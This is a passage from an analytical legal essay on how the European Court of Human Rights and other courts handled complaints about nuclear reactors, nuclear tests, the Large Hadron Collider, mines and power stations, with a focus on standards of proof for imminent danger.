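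This evidence was less complete than it looks. The annual reports came from the HSK, so they could hardly confirm its own earlier assessment independently. The 1998 team came to examine the regulator, although six of its eleven members also visited the plant. The residents pointed out that this team had criticised a shortage of staff and a lack of guidelines that left the assessment of fire and earthquake risks too vague. A reactor in excellent condition for its age can still have a design that offers less protection than a newer one, which was the institute's main point.

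The HSK's independence has also looked weaker since. Its successor, the Swiss Federal Nuclear Safety Inspectorate (ENSI), accepts in *Convention on Nuclear Safety 2025* (2025) that the inspectorate's subordination to the energy office until the end of 2008 contravened the independence required by the international Convention on Nuclear Safety. That treaty had bound Switzerland since December 1996, after the licence decision but more than three years before the judgment. This does not show that the HSK was wrong about Beznau II, but it weakens a paragraph in which the Court used the advisers' independence as a reason to trust them.

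The Court also treated later evidence unevenly. It admitted that the inspections had no direct bearing on the dangers of 1994, but thought they tended to confirm the Council's expertise. In February 2000 the residents submitted material about British Nuclear Fuels, whose staff had falsified safety data for nuclear fuel between 1996 and 1998. Customers in Switzerland were among those affected. The Court replied that the material concerned a later period and did not show the necessary danger either.

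### Tenable or shown

The standard of proof, already unclear after Mühleberg, became even less clear. In paragraph 48 the Court said that it had to ascertain whether the residents' arguments were "sufficiently tenable", not whether they were well-founded under Swiss law. Three paragraphs later it rejected the case because it did not accept that the new report "showed" that the reactor exposed the residents personally to a serious, specific and, above all, imminent danger. Showing a danger means convincing the judge that it is real, which is a stricter test than making a tenable argument that may turn out to be wrong.

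The two paragraphs can be reconciled, though with difficulty, by applying the first to law and the second to facts. The residents would then need only a tenable argument that Swiss law protected them, but full proof of the danger. However, Switzerland no longer disputed the legal point, and paragraph 48 directly follows the Court's summary of the disagreement about the expert report, so it presumably concerns that report at least in part.

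A better defence of the result is that the institute's criticisms, even if all correct, showed that the reactor fell short of newer designs, not that it was about to fail. The Court could therefore have found that the report contained no tenable argument that the danger was imminent. But it would then have had no need to compare the institute's work with that of the HSK and the international missions. Half the Commission had also read the report and found it sufficient, so at least some experienced human rights lawyers could accept the argument.

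The residents had anticipated this problem and asked the Court to change the test. They distinguished the right to have a court examine the licence from a possible right under Swiss law to have the plant closed, and argued that proof of a serious risk should be enough for a court to examine the licence. If they had to prove that an accident was imminent just to get into court, they argued, the procedural right would be no different in practice from the substantive one.

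The Court did not reply to this request and applied the old formula. The residents' criticism was sound, but their proposal was too broad. Any large reactor can cause serious harm over a wide area, so objectors in Austria would qualify under a test of seriousness alone as easily as those in Villigen, a village in zone 1. The Court could have required applicants to show that they were more exposed to a serious risk than the general public, and to provide tenable evidence of a particular defect. The residents might well have met that test, and it would have excluded most of the 18,400 objectors.

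Relying on property did not help the applicants either. In the Mühleberg case the Court had considered only physical integrity. Here it accepted that the dispute also concerned property, but saw no material difference between the two groups of applicants, because neither had ever claimed compensation for an economic loss. It is therefore still open whether a resident would succeed by proving that the licence lowers the value of her house today.

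The second case helps with only one ambiguity, the meaning of "imminent". In the Mühleberg case, the German headnote in the Swiss official reporter used a word that can also mean "direct". In JAAC's *Athanassoglou et autres c / Suisse* (2000), the headnote uses *drohend*, which means impending or threatening. This makes it harder to argue that a direct danger is enough when it is not also near in time.

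### One in 100,000 a year

The Federal Council had relied on a probabilistic analysis of Beznau II, but the Court cited no figures from it and, as in the Mühleberg case, set no numerical threshold.

Analysts measure a reactor's safety partly by its core damage frequency, the estimated chance per year that the core loses its cooling and begins to melt. ENSI's *Probabilistische Sicherheitsanalyse (PSA)* (2025), a guideline for Swiss plants, requires the operator to identify ways to reduce the risk if this frequency is above 1 in 100,000 a year, and to carry them out where appropriate. Suppose, for illustration, that a reactor has a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year. This is not an estimate for Beznau II, and the guideline did not exist in 1994.

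The chance of getting through one year without core damage is then 0.99999. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of getting through a ten-year licence is 0.99999 multiplied by itself ten times. The chance of at least one accident is what remains:

1 − 0.99999¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001, or about 1 in 10,000.

Core damage does not necessarily injure anyone outside the plant. ENSI's *Aufsichtsbericht 2025* (2026) divides these analyses into three levels: the path to core damage, the release of radioactive material, and the damage in the surrounding area. ENSI requires operators to carry out only the first two, so nobody has to calculate the number that would matter most to a resident, her own chance of being harmed.

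The second level can be used to estimate it roughly. The guideline also requires operators to look for improvements if the frequency of a large early release is above 1 in a million a year, or about 1 in 100,000 over ten years. A resident's chance of being injured by such a release is lower than the chance of the release itself, because injury also depends on the wind, the warning time and whether she is at home.

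Both sides could use these figures. Switzerland could say that a chance of less than 1 in 100,000 is clearly remote. The residents could answer that a slightly higher risk would oblige the operator to look for improvements, and that a risk which calls for work on the reactor should be enough for a hearing. Neither judgment settles the matter. The number of people at risk does not count, because each applicant has to show a danger to herself, and her own chance of harm is just as small if the same release would harm 10,000 people.

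The estimates are also uncertain. A study of old Swiss reactors, hosted by the anti-nuclear group Greenpeace (2019), put the possible error at a factor of at least 100. At 1 in 1,000 a year, the risk over a ten-year licence would be about 1 in 100. The regulator, ENSI, has more confidence in the method. Its *Antworten PSA an M Kühni* (2011), a reply to a sceptical questioner, says the analyses are meant to estimate risk as realistically as the state of science allows. But the analyses leave out sabotage, terrorism and war, so their results would not reflect part of what the Öko-Institut had criticised at Beznau.

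Beznau II was still producing electricity in 2025, but its operating record cannot settle the disagreement. Even at the pessimistic frequency of 1 in 1,000 a year, a reactor has a 97% chance of running for thirty years without core damage.

A court could still use such numbers, because they turn a list of defects into something it can compare. In 2018 the institute and the regulator had another dispute about Beznau, over a flood that might strike while the steam generators were out of service and fuel was still in the reactor. In its *Stellungnahme zum Gutachten des Oekoinstituts* (2018), the regulator, ENSI, answered that the plant was in this state for only about ten days at a time, and that the complete scenario had a frequency below 1 in a million a year. A judge can ask where such a figure comes from, but would find it much harder to use a finding that one reactor is "very seriously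 flawed" compared with another.

However, an annual frequency cannot prove that an accident is imminent. If the risk is a constant 1 in 100,000 a year, it is about 1 in 36.5 million on any given day, from the first day of the licence to the last. A higher frequency makes an accident more likely but does not show when it will happen. To show that an accident is imminent, an applicant needs evidence that something has changed, such as a failed test or a growing crack.

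### A danger common to all reactors

In paragraph 52 the Court concluded from the residents' own pleadings that they appeared to be alleging a general danger from all nuclear plants more than a specific and imminent danger to themselves. The residents had written that every nuclear power station releases radiation during normal operation and so endangers health, and that it was necessary to take "a decision of principle in respect of nuclear energy".

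This statement damaged the residents' case. If the objection is to features that all reactors share, a judge who upholds it would have to apply the same reasoning to every other Swiss reactor, and the case becomes one about whether Switzerland should have nuclear power. The residents had also referred to a high residual risk of "unforeseen scenarios", which nobody can describe specifically because, by definition, nobody has identified them.

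But a danger common to all facilities of one kind can still affect individuals personally. Any rubbish tip may leak, yet the Zanders could complain about the tip beside their well. The radiation that a reactor releases in normal operation reaches its neighbours now, so a complaint about it raises no problem of imminence. The residents' complaint about these releases was weak because they gave the Court no evidence that such small amounts would seriously harm them, and it would have been clearer to reject the complaint on that ground.

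The finding also did not fit the Öko-Institut's report, which criticised Beznau II specifically, arguing that it was less safe than comparable reactors elsewhere. The Court's wording leaves some room for this, since the Court said that "many" of the residents' grounds concerned nuclear energy as such and introduced the criticism that followed with the words "to this extent". Later applicants can reasonably take paragraph 52 as a warning that attacking the technology in general may weaken good evidence about one installation.

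### Who decides about nuclear power

The Court also said that the residents wanted to use Article 6 to contest nuclear energy itself, or at least to transfer the final decision on individual plants from the government to the courts. In paragraph 54 it said that how best to regulate nuclear power was "a policy decision" for each state to make through its own democratic procedures.

This is close to the argument Trechsel made in the Mühleberg case, which Switzerland quoted again here. It is also hard to reconcile with paragraph 45, where the Court repeated its earlier statement that the Federal Council's decision was more like a judicial act than a general policy decision. The two statements are compatible if they concern different decisions. Parliament makes policy when it permits nuclear power and sets the conditions for a licence, and the Federal Council applies that policy when it checks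 whether a particular reactor meets them. But the residents wanted a court to review the Federal Council's decision, and Parliament's freedom to make policy does not explain why they could not have that review.

The Court may have meant that each state can also choose who checks the conditions. But this is true only where Article 6 does not apply, because the purpose of Article 6 is to take that choice away from the state. The state's freedom to choose therefore cannot be the reason Article 6 does not apply.

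Paragraph 54 makes more sense as a statement about national law, on which the rights protected by Article 6 depend. The Court said Swiss law allowed the residents to object on the grounds in section 5, but once the Council had extended the licence, they had only the ordinary rights of neighbours under the Civil Code, against nuisance and de facto expropriation. A state that wants to keep neighbours out of its licensing decisions can therefore write a statute that protects only the public and gives no individual a claim.

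Switzerland had not clearly done this with section 5. In paragraph 44 the Court had accepted that Swiss law gave the residents the rights they relied on, so it could not consistently decide the case on the ground that they had no such rights. The result therefore depends on the finding that the link was too remote, and the passage on policy adds little to that finding.

The Court also left open whether the Civil Code would have given access to an adequate court to anyone who *could* show a serious, specific and imminent danger. Switzerland claimed that a civil judge could even have ordered the plant to close. That is hard to believe, since under the Swiss Federal Court's case-law only the licensing procedure could deal with nuclear safety.

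### The five dissenters

Judges Costa, Tulkens, Fischbach, Casadevall and Maruste wrote a joint dissent. They began from the principle, which most European countries accept, that a court must be able to review what the executive does. They thought the danger of nuclear installations made such review more necessary, and that popular votes in favour of nuclear energy did not make it pointless.

They also thought it "virtually impossible to prove imminent danger in the case of inherently dangerous installations", because nobody had foreseen the disasters that had already happened. A later fault at Beznau II is a small example of the difficulty. In its report on 2025, ENSI describes latent faults, which would keep a standby component from working fully if needed and can go unnoticed until the next test. In 2024, a broken housing on a control flap in Beznau II was one such fault. It accounted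 for 48% of that year's cumulative risk, ENSI's measure of the extra risk from unavailable equipment and unplanned shutdowns. No accident followed, but a neighbour can hardly be expected to prove a rise in risk that the operator itself may not know about.

The dissenters' main objection was that the wrong court had assessed the evidence. Under the principle of subsidiarity, national authorities deal with a complaint first and the European Court reviews what they have done. Here no Swiss court had examined whether the reactor threatened the residents, so the European Court did so and "acted as a court of first instance" on technical questions. The dissenters accepted that claims in the general interest had to be kept out, but thought national courts were better placed to recognise them.

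The majority did not respond, though it had a good answer. The Strasbourg court must decide whether Article 6 applies before it can find a violation. If a national court always had to decide whether the link was close enough, states would have to provide a court for everyone who alleged a link, including the objectors in Austria. The "directly decisive" requirement would then exclude nobody, because even the many who lost would already have received the access to a court that was in dispute.

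That answer justifies the Court in looking at the evidence, but not so closely. The Court could have asked only whether the institute's report made it tenable that these particular residents were in danger, as paragraph 48 suggests, and left a Swiss court to decide between the institute and the HSK. That would have kept a filter without requiring the Court to evaluate inspection missions and annual safety reports itself. Swiss courts proved able to handle such questions in later litigation about Beznau.

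### From remoteness to the right to life

In the Mühleberg case the Court had dealt with Article 13 in one sentence. In paragraph 59 of *Athanassoglou* it gave reasons, starting from the rule that Article 13 covers only arguable claims. The residents complained that they could not challenge the Federal Council's decision in court, and the Court had already found that decision too remotely connected with their lives, physical integrity and property. It held that, for the same reason, they had no arguable claim that the decision violated Article 2, the right to life, or Article 8, which they relied on to protect their physical integrity.

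This is an improvement, because the Swiss rights and the Convention rights protect much the same interests. A decision that barely affects a person's safety under one is unlikely to affect it much under the other. But the legal questions are different. A state may fail in its duty to protect life by regulating a dangerous activity badly, even if no accident is imminent. The Öko-Institut had argued that Switzerland tolerated standards that other countries would reject, which is a criticism of regulation. The Court did not explain why a claim based on that criticism was not even arguable. The five dissenters thought the claim was arguable, and that an objection to the Federal Council, with no appeal, was not an effective remedy.

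The finding also concerns only the Federal Council's decision "as such". In paragraph 60 the Court declined to consider what would follow if somebody had an arguable claim that the *operation* of the reactor violated Articles 2 or 8. It did not hold that Switzerland had done enough to protect the residents' lives.

The Court uses another test to decide whether a state has failed to protect somebody from a known threat. It comes from *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998), a case about a teacher who became obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman, and in 1988 shot and wounded him and killed his father. The family argued that the police had ignored the warning signs. The Court held that a state violates Article 2 if the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified individual from the criminal acts of another person, and failed to take reasonable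 measures within their powers that might have avoided the risk.

"Real and immediate" closely resembles "serious, specific and imminent", and both tests require a danger that is close to a particular person. However, the Court did not mention *Osman* in the Beznau case, and the two tests have different consequences. An applicant who meets the *Osman* test, which depends on what the authorities knew and could reasonably have done, has proved a violation of the right to life. The *Athanassoglou* test depends on what the applicants themselves can show, and meeting it only allows them to argue their case before a national court, where they may still lose.

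The similar wording suggests that for neighbours of a reactor, getting a hearing may not be much easier than proving that the state is responsible for a death, although one would expect it to be. The Beznau residents had meant this when they said that the procedural right was turning into the substantive one. The Osman family's case shows that the two questions can have different answers. The family lost under Article 2 because they had not shown that the police knew or ought to have known of the risk, but won under Article 6 because the English courts had struck out their negligence claim under a rule that shielded the police from liability. However, the Court later retreated from its Article 6 reasoning in *Z and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2001). The Osmans were also suing over a death that had already happened, which made the link to their own rights obvious.

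Failing the access test therefore does not determine whether the state is responsible. If the core of Beznau II had melted in 2001, the judgment of April 2000 would not have prevented survivors from arguing that Switzerland had failed to protect life.

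## French nuclear tests and the Large Hadron Collider

The Swiss residents lived within a few kilometres of a reactor whose fuel everyone agreed was dangerous. People who feared French nuclear tests in the Pacific, or a new particle accelerator near Geneva, had a harder case to make, because many of them lived far from the source and scientists disagreed about whether the danger existed. Their complaints raise the question of whether the size of a feared harm can make up for weak proof of its cause, which the Swiss judgments did not address.

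### Nineteen residents of French Polynesia

In June 1995 President Jacques Chirac announced that France would resume nuclear tests in the South Pacific, which it had suspended in 1992. Nineteen residents of French Polynesia complained to the European Commission of Human Rights. Some had worked on Mururoa, one of the test atolls, and some had illnesses of unclear cause, such as paralysis and hair loss. They relied on their rights to life, private life and property, and on the ban on inhuman treatment. They also alleged discrimination. According to European Sources Online, they accused the government of choosing Mururoa only because it was more acceptable to French public opinion.

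On 4 December 1995, in *Tauira and Others v. France*, the Commission rejected the complaint because the applicants were not victims. In *Noel Narvii Tauira und 18 Andere c. Frankreich*, Kley-Struller (1997) translated the reasoning into German and added a commentary. He knew of no earlier decision that had examined in detail whether a potential environmental danger can make somebody a victim.

The Swiss residents had no difficulty qualifying as victims, because the violation they alleged, the lack of a court, had already happened. The Polynesians complained mainly of future harm from the new tests. The Commission started from the principle that individuals can use complaints to establish violations after the event but not to prevent them, though it allowed exceptions, such as extradition. In *Soering v. the United Kingdom* (1989), a man wanted for murder in the United States could complain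 about death row before Britain had extradited him.

To qualify for the exception, an applicant must offer reasonable and convincing evidence that a violation affecting him personally is probable. The Commission said that pointing to the inherent risks of nuclear energy is not enough, since many human activities create risks. He must make an arguable and detailed claim that the authorities' inadequate precautions make damage so probable that it can count as a violation. The consequences must not be too remote.

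Unlike the Mühleberg formula, this test requires a failure by the authorities. It does not require imminence. When Tauira and two other residents of Tahiti brought a parallel complaint to the UN's Human Rights Committee, France argued there that the risk had to make a violation "imminent". The Commission's test also requires both an arguable claim and convincing evidence, the same mixture of standards that later appeared in *Athanassoglou*.

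The applicants had filed scientific reports and articles as evidence that new tests would increase the risk of contamination, and France filed others that contradicted them. The Commission said that it could not judge the scientific validity of either side's reports. When the applicants said they feared that pressure from earlier explosions might now cause the atoll to break apart, the Commission replied that scientists disputed this so strongly that the applicants could not rely on it. A court that declines to choose between experts still has to decide which side the uncertainty counts against. The Commission counted it entirely against the applicants without explaining why.

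The rest of the decision is easier to defend. Nobody disputed that the risk had fallen sharply since France moved its tests underground in 1975, or that only one underground accident had occurred, in 1979, when a charge exploded at too shallow a depth. The applicants had not shown that France was neglecting precautions against another accident. They also did not document the harm they attributed to earlier tests. They supplied no hospital records, and those who alleged property damage had no proof of ownership or loss. The applicants who had neither worked on Mururoa nor lost property lived more than 1,000 km away and feared contaminated migratory fish, a consequence the Commission considered too remote.

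Kley-Struller thought that the tests could in principle have violated the Convention, but that the applicants had made it easy for the Commission to reject their case. He wrote that their complaint was more political than legal and relied on general reports when they needed years of treatment records. This criticism is only partly fair, because the applicants also said that the authorities had refused them access to their medical files. The Commission dismissed that allegation because they had not documented it either.

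A rule that requires documents favours the party that holds them. *Radiological risk imposition as environmental violence* argues that French authorities created or tolerated gaps in information that still hinder victims seeking compensation. Proof can remain difficult even after the harm has happened. According to a report of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, the compensation scheme's exposure threshold of one millisievert has no scientific legitimacy.

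### The same test for a steelworks

The test also applies to ordinary industry. In *Asselbourg and Others v. Luxembourg* (1999), 78 residents and Greenpeace complained to the European Court of Human Rights about an electric steelworks that would melt scrap. The nearest resident lived 300 metres from the site. The applicants had asked Luxembourg's Conseil d'Etat, which heard appeals against industrial licences, for stricter conditions on dioxin, dust and noise. The Conseil d'Etat dismissed their case for lack of standing because they had not shown harm to themselves that was "if not probable, … at least reasonably foreseeable".

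The Strasbourg court applied the *Tauira* test in almost the same words and declared the application inadmissible. It found that mentioning the pollution risks of making steel from scrap was not enough, and that the licence conditions were not evidently so inadequate as to be "a serious infringement of the principle of precaution". The precautionary principle, which critics had found lacking in the Mühleberg judgment, appears here. But it helps an applicant only if she can show that the state seriously infringed it, so the uncertainty still counts against her. By then the plant had been running for more than five years. Residents complained of smells but gave the Court little evidence of how bad these were or how they affected daily life, and living 300 metres away did not make up for the lack of evidence.

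On access to a court, the judges referred to *Balmer-Schafroth* but borrowed the Conseil d'Etat's phrase, finding no direct link between the licence conditions and damage that was at least reasonably foreseeable. Reasonable foreseeability is much easier to show than imminence. Swiss authorities, for example, had foreseen a reactor accident clearly enough to hand out iodine tablets. But the passage carries little weight, because the Court did not decide whether the proceedings were directly decisive. It rejected the complaint mainly because the Conseil d'Etat was a court with full power to review the licence. A year later, in *Athanassoglou*, the Grand Chamber again required an imminent danger.

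### Four attempts to stop the collider

The Large Hadron Collider belongs to CERN, an intergovernmental physics laboratory near Geneva. It accelerates two beams of protons almost to the speed of light in a 27 km ring-shaped tunnel and makes them collide. Under some theories of gravity, the collisions could produce microscopic black holes. Opponents feared that one might survive, absorb the matter around it and eventually consume the Earth.

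Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) reviewed the collider's safety for CERN and found no risk. Physicists who defended the collider argued that the black holes might never form and that, if they did, they should evaporate at once through Hawking radiation. They added that even if the black holes were stable, cosmic rays have always caused comparable collisions in the atmosphere without harm. They also argued that if such objects could destroy celestial bodies, the very dense stars known as white dwarfs and neutron stars could not exist.

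Opponents of the collider could hardly sue CERN in its host countries, because treaties give it immunity from their courts. A Swiss court dismissed a suit in 2008 for that reason, according to *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009). Others therefore took governments to court. One applicant, Goritschnig, filed a complaint against Austria, a CERN member, and asked the European Court of Human Rights for an interim measure to halt the collider's planned start. The Court refused in August 2008 in a short e-mail that gave no reasons, so it is impossible to know whether the judges doubted the danger, Austria's responsibility for CERN or the applicant's status as a victim.

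In Hawaii, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued the US Department of Energy over the Large Hadron Collider without a lawyer. They relied on a statute that requires an environmental impact statement before major federal actions, so winning would have brought them at most a report and a delay. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case in 2008 for lack of jurisdiction, because American funding and participation did not connect the government closely enough with the project. She accepted that scientists disagreed and that the debate concerned "more than just the physicists", but suggested that it belonged in politics.

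### The German court on size and proof

The complainant was a German citizen living in Zurich, about 220 km from CERN, who thought that in the worst case the planet had less than five years left. She wanted Germany to use its rights as a CERN member to keep the collider at energies that older machines had already reached. Two administrative courts refused her an urgent order, and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court then declined to accept her complaint on 18 February 2010 (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010, 2 BvR 2502/08).

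The German court did not object that she lived far away or that she faced the same danger as everyone else. The requirement of a *personal* danger might have caused difficulty in Strasbourg, at least if it means the applicant must be more exposed than other people. But a person who would die with everyone else is still personally affected, and the German judges saw no need to discuss the point. They also let her proceed without waiting for a final judgment in the ordinary courts, because the collider would reach the energy she feared before then and, if she was right, she would lose her rights permanently.

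The court accepted much of her argument on the main question. The constitutional right to life obliges the state to protect people, and the greater the possible harm, the lower the probability that triggers this duty. If many people could suffer serious harm, early signs of it are in principle enough. If the harm would be "apocalyptic" in extent, science and technology must have practically ruled out that the project could cause it. If such a harm is a comprehensible possibility that scientists are discussing, or at least cannot fully exclude, the state must take precautions. If the state itself helps create the risk, it must stop doing so.

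This is nearly the reverse of the Mühleberg formula, which required imminence above all and did not relax that requirement for larger disasters. The lower threshold did not help the claimant, because the court applied it only to probability, and she still had to give a coherent account of how the experiments could lead to the disaster. The court reasoned that if authorities had to disprove every public warning, they could not distinguish the warnings they had to pursue from "irrelevant hypothetical prophecies".

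The court held that general distrust of the laws of physics was not enough and that a critic had to engage with the evidence against her. Some of her supporting ideas, with names such as "atto-quasar", were unpublished and not worked out even in outline. In the court's view, she also could not assert a catastrophe and treat its possibility as proof that the experiment was dangerous, since the same method could stop any research project. Even the minority of scientists who thought a disaster possible claimed only that nobody had refuted their models, which rested on many uncertain premises. In the English version in the news report *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), the court found that she had no "coherent account" of how the disaster would happen.

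The Bundesverfassungsgericht contrasted her case with its earlier decisions on nuclear power. In those, everyone agreed that the reactors contained deadly radioactivity, and the dispute was about whether engineers could control it. She wanted the state to remove a danger whose existence she had not plausibly explained. This distinction would have favoured the residents near Mühleberg and Beznau, because they could describe how a failed cooling system leads to a release of radiation. But they could not show that this was likely to happen soon.

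A court has good reason to insist on a causal account even when the stakes are enormous. Without one, a claimant can always name a bigger disaster, and someone else can name an equally large one on the other side. Johnson notes that the physicist Stephen Hawking called the collider vital to the survival of the human race. If only size counted, a tiny chance that Hawking was right would weigh as heavily in favour of running the machine as a tiny chance of a black hole would weigh against it. Only evidence about causes can give a court a reason to take one possibility more seriously than the other.

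The court's test of her account is easier to criticise. It said that a claimant's supporting assumptions must not contradict the field's accepted background knowledge, but accepted knowledge about new dangers can change quickly. Johnson records that in 1999 the accepted view was that no accelerator in the foreseeable future would be powerful enough to create black holes. By 2001 theorists had shown that the collider might do so if space has extra dimensions. A claimant who predicted this in 1999 would have contradicted accepted knowledge and failed the German test, though she would have been right about that step.

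The court partly guarded against this by requiring the government to gather information as broadly as possible and consider every defensible scientific view, though it need not adopt them all. Judges check whether the government has done so and do not choose between the theories themselves. This works well if the government's advisers are competent and independent. According to Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*, a later German ruling relied on safety reports from 2003 and 2008 by CERN, the organisation that ran the project.

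### Judging the scientists

Johnson, an American law professor, began with the problem that a judge cannot check the physics. An American court can grant a preliminary injunction, which stops an activity until trial, if the plaintiff raises serious questions and shows that the hardships tip sharply in her favour. The loss of the Earth clearly outweighs a delay to research. But the judge lacks the expertise to decide whether the questions are serious, and the experts on both sides have a personal stake, because some fear for their careers and others for their lives.

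Calculation does not solve the problem either. Economists often measure a risk by its expected loss, which is the probability of the loss multiplied by its size. If the loss of the Earth is infinite, a probability of exactly zero gives an expected loss of zero, while a probability of one in a trillion gives an infinite expected loss. CERN's assurance that there was no risk "of any significance whatsoever" is consistent with both probabilities.

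Using a finite figure makes the result depend on guesswork. Judge Richard Posner had estimated the value of an earlier American collider, which some feared might produce a different kind of dangerous matter. He put its benefits at $2.1 billion, its costs at $1.7 billion, the chance of catastrophe over ten years at one in a million, and the loss from a catastrophe at $500 trillion. The expected loss is then $500 million, which makes the project $100 million worse than doing nothing. Johnson changed two of the guesses, raising the benefits to $3 billion and lowering the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000, which turned the deficit into a gain of $1.1 billion.

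Johnson's figure for the loss, $180 trillion, appears to leave out Posner's doubling of the total to allow for future generations. With that doubling, the loss is about $350 trillion and the gain about $950 million. Johnson's point still holds, because whether the answer is positive or negative still depends on numbers that nobody can defend.

He therefore proposed that judges assess how reliable the safety assurance is without trying to decide whether it is correct. They would look at four possible sources of error:

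- the underlying theory may be defective, which is more likely if it is new or changing fast
- particular researchers may have miscalculated or relied on bad data
- the organisation may have fallen into groupthink or other unintentional misjudgment
- self-interest or ambition may have influenced the result

Courts know how to examine most of this. The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* blamed NASA's organisational culture as much as the foam that damaged the shuttle. Johnson argued that a serious weakness under even one heading could justify an injunction. His preliminary assessment was unfavourable to CERN, partly because physicists had abandoned two earlier safety arguments as theory changed. He took no position on whether a court should stop the collider.

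Johnson's four headings help a judge estimate the chance that a safety argument is wrong, but they leave out the chance that the collider would destroy the Earth if the argument is wrong. The chance of disaster is these two numbers multiplied together. If a judge concludes that the argument has a one in ten chance of being wrong, the second number could still be one in two or one in a trillion, and CERN's culture and finances don't help to estimate it. The judge has to return to the physics to assess how plausible the feared mechanism is. The German requirement of a coherent account addresses this second number.

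The headings also do not separate dangerous projects from safe ones very well. Any large experiment at the edge of knowledge relies on recent theory, and its staff want it to go ahead. CERN's revisions to its safety arguments can also be read in its favour. After a respected theorist questioned whether black holes evaporate, CERN stopped resting its safety case on evaporation, as a responsive organisation should. The argument from surviving stars depends less on new theory, because it is based on what would already have happened if stable black holes were dangerous. As with Beznau II, years of operation without an accident cannot show whether the suspicion was justified.

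Johnson relied on a 1946 American precedent, *Harris Stanley Coal & Land Co. v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway Co.*, in which a railway wanted to stop a mine from removing the pillars of coal that supported a mountainside above its track. The trial judge refused an injunction because he thought a landslide was too unlikely to hit a passing train. The appeal court reversed him, saying that a court of equity "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Johnson considered this reasoning highly applicable to black holes. But the trial judge had found that the ground would probably slip, and the remaining uncertainty was whether a slide would reach the railway while a train was there. The case supports requiring a lower probability of harm when the mechanism of the danger is established, so it is a better precedent for a reactor's neighbours than for the collider's opponents.

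Johnson's questions are more useful for deciding how far to trust an official assessment. In *Athanassoglou*, they would have led the European Court of Human Rights to examine the independence of the Swiss nuclear inspectorate more closely. In *Tauira*, it would have mattered that France, which was planning the tests, was also said to be withholding the medical files.

Weaknesses of that kind may justify an independent review or a court hearing even when they do not justify stopping a project. An injunction granted by mistake could set research back years, while an unnecessary hearing mainly wastes time and legal fees. The size of a possible disaster is therefore a better argument for a hearing than for an injunction, provided the applicant can explain how the disaster would happen. Two administrative courts had already heard the collider's German opponent, while the Swiss residents, who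 could explain the danger much better, were still asking for a hearing.

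## Later industrial licence disputes at Strasbourg

In the 25 years after the two nuclear judgments, the Court heard licence disputes brought by people living near mines, power stations, gas terminals and dams. Several of them succeeded on the point that the Swiss residents had lost.

Two explanations are plausible. Applicants may succeed when a national court or safety agency has already found the activity dangerous, so the Strasbourg judges need not choose between experts. Or they may succeed when national law gives them a broad right, such as a right to a healthy environment, which a licence can affect even if no accident occurs.

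### Temelín

*Sdružení Jihočeské Matky c. République tchèque* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights case most similar to the Swiss residents' case, failed in the same way. The applicant was an association founded by people living near the Temelín nuclear plant. The communist authorities of Czechoslovakia had approved the plant in 1986, in a procedure in which only the state took part. In the 1990s the operator needed permission for many changes because it was replacing Soviet technology with American.

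A 1992 Czech law gave such associations the right to take part in any administrative procedure that could affect nature or the landscape. The building office admitted this one to a single procedure, about an auxiliary building, and left it out of six others, including one on changes to both reactor buildings. Local nature-protection officials had advised that none of the six affected nature. The Environment Ministry disagreed, and in 1999 its inspectors found that in fourteen procedures, including all six, nobody had carried out the impact study that the law required. The Czech courts accepted the local officials' view and refused to hear the association's challenges. The association could not be a party to any nuclear licensing procedure, because the atomic law made the company applying for the licence the only party.

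*Folkman v. the Czech Republic* (2006) also concerned Temelín. The environmental guide by the Court's Registry cites both decisions and *Athanassoglou* as cases in which the outcome of the proceedings was not directly decisive for the applicants' rights.

### The gold mine at Bergama

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Taşkın and Others v. Turkey* (2004) concerned a mine near Bergama, in western Turkey, where a company planned to extract gold with cyanide. Several of the ten applicants lived in a village 300 metres from the mine, and another, a former mayor of Bergama, lived ten kilometres away.

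The Environment Ministry issued a permit in October 1994, after an impact report that had taken 27 months to prepare. The residents challenged it, lost at first instance and won in the Supreme Administrative Court in May 1997. That court used the same kind of evidence as the ministry, namely the impact report and several expert reports. These described permeable soil, a risk of earthquakes, floods in the area planned for the waste, and groundwater that local people used. Cyanide and heavy metals might seep into that groundwater for twenty to fifty years. The experts had nevertheless supported the permit because they trusted the company to act in good faith and the authorities to supervise it, but the judges did not think that was enough.

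The provincial governor did not close the mine until February 1998, nine months after the judgment. Gendarmes who inspected the site the following month found that the company had already used three tonnes of cyanide. The Prime Minister then commissioned a new report from the national research institute TÜBİTAK. Its experts concluded in 1999 that the company's extra safety measures had removed the risks or reduced them to an acceptable level, and the authorities relied on this finding to let the mine operate. The European Court of Human Rights found violations of Articles 6 and 8 because the authorities had not carried out the judgment and had then tried to avoid its effect by making new decisions.

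According to the Registry's guide, the Court based the applicants' right on the Turkish constitution, which guarantees a healthy and balanced environment. It relied on the Supreme Administrative Court's assessment of the risk to decide that the right was "civil", concluding that the mine directly affected the protection of the applicants' physical integrity. The Swiss residents had to prove the danger themselves, whereas in this case a national court had already established it. Much of the danger that court found was not imminent in any ordinary sense, since it concerned seepage that might happen over several decades.

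The Bergama case also differs from the Swiss ones in a way that limits its value as a precedent. The residents had already won in the national courts, and they went to Strasbourg because the government was ignoring the judgment. It would have been odd for the Court to hold that a judgment annulling the permit of the mine next door was not decisive for their rights, since that would have left the government free to disregard it. Applicants who never got a hearing in a national court cannot make that argument.

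### 250 kilometres away and one kilometre away

Distance from the source explains less about these cases than one might expect. In *Okyay and Others v. Turkey* (2005), the applicants lived in a city about 250 km from three coal-fired power stations. They asked the authorities to shut the stations down and got no reply. Turkish courts then ordered the stations to stop operating because they lacked the required permits for construction, gas emissions and waste water, but the government kept them running.

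Relying on experts, a Turkish administrative court had found that the stations had already caused pollution harmful to health and that further operation could do irreparable harm. The European Court of Human Rights recorded this finding, which was stronger than the one in *Taşkın*. The applicants relied on the same constitutional right as the Bergama residents, and Article 6 applied. The Court also noted that Turkish law let the applicants sue over threats to the environment and claim compensation if the authorities failed to carry out a judgment in their favour.

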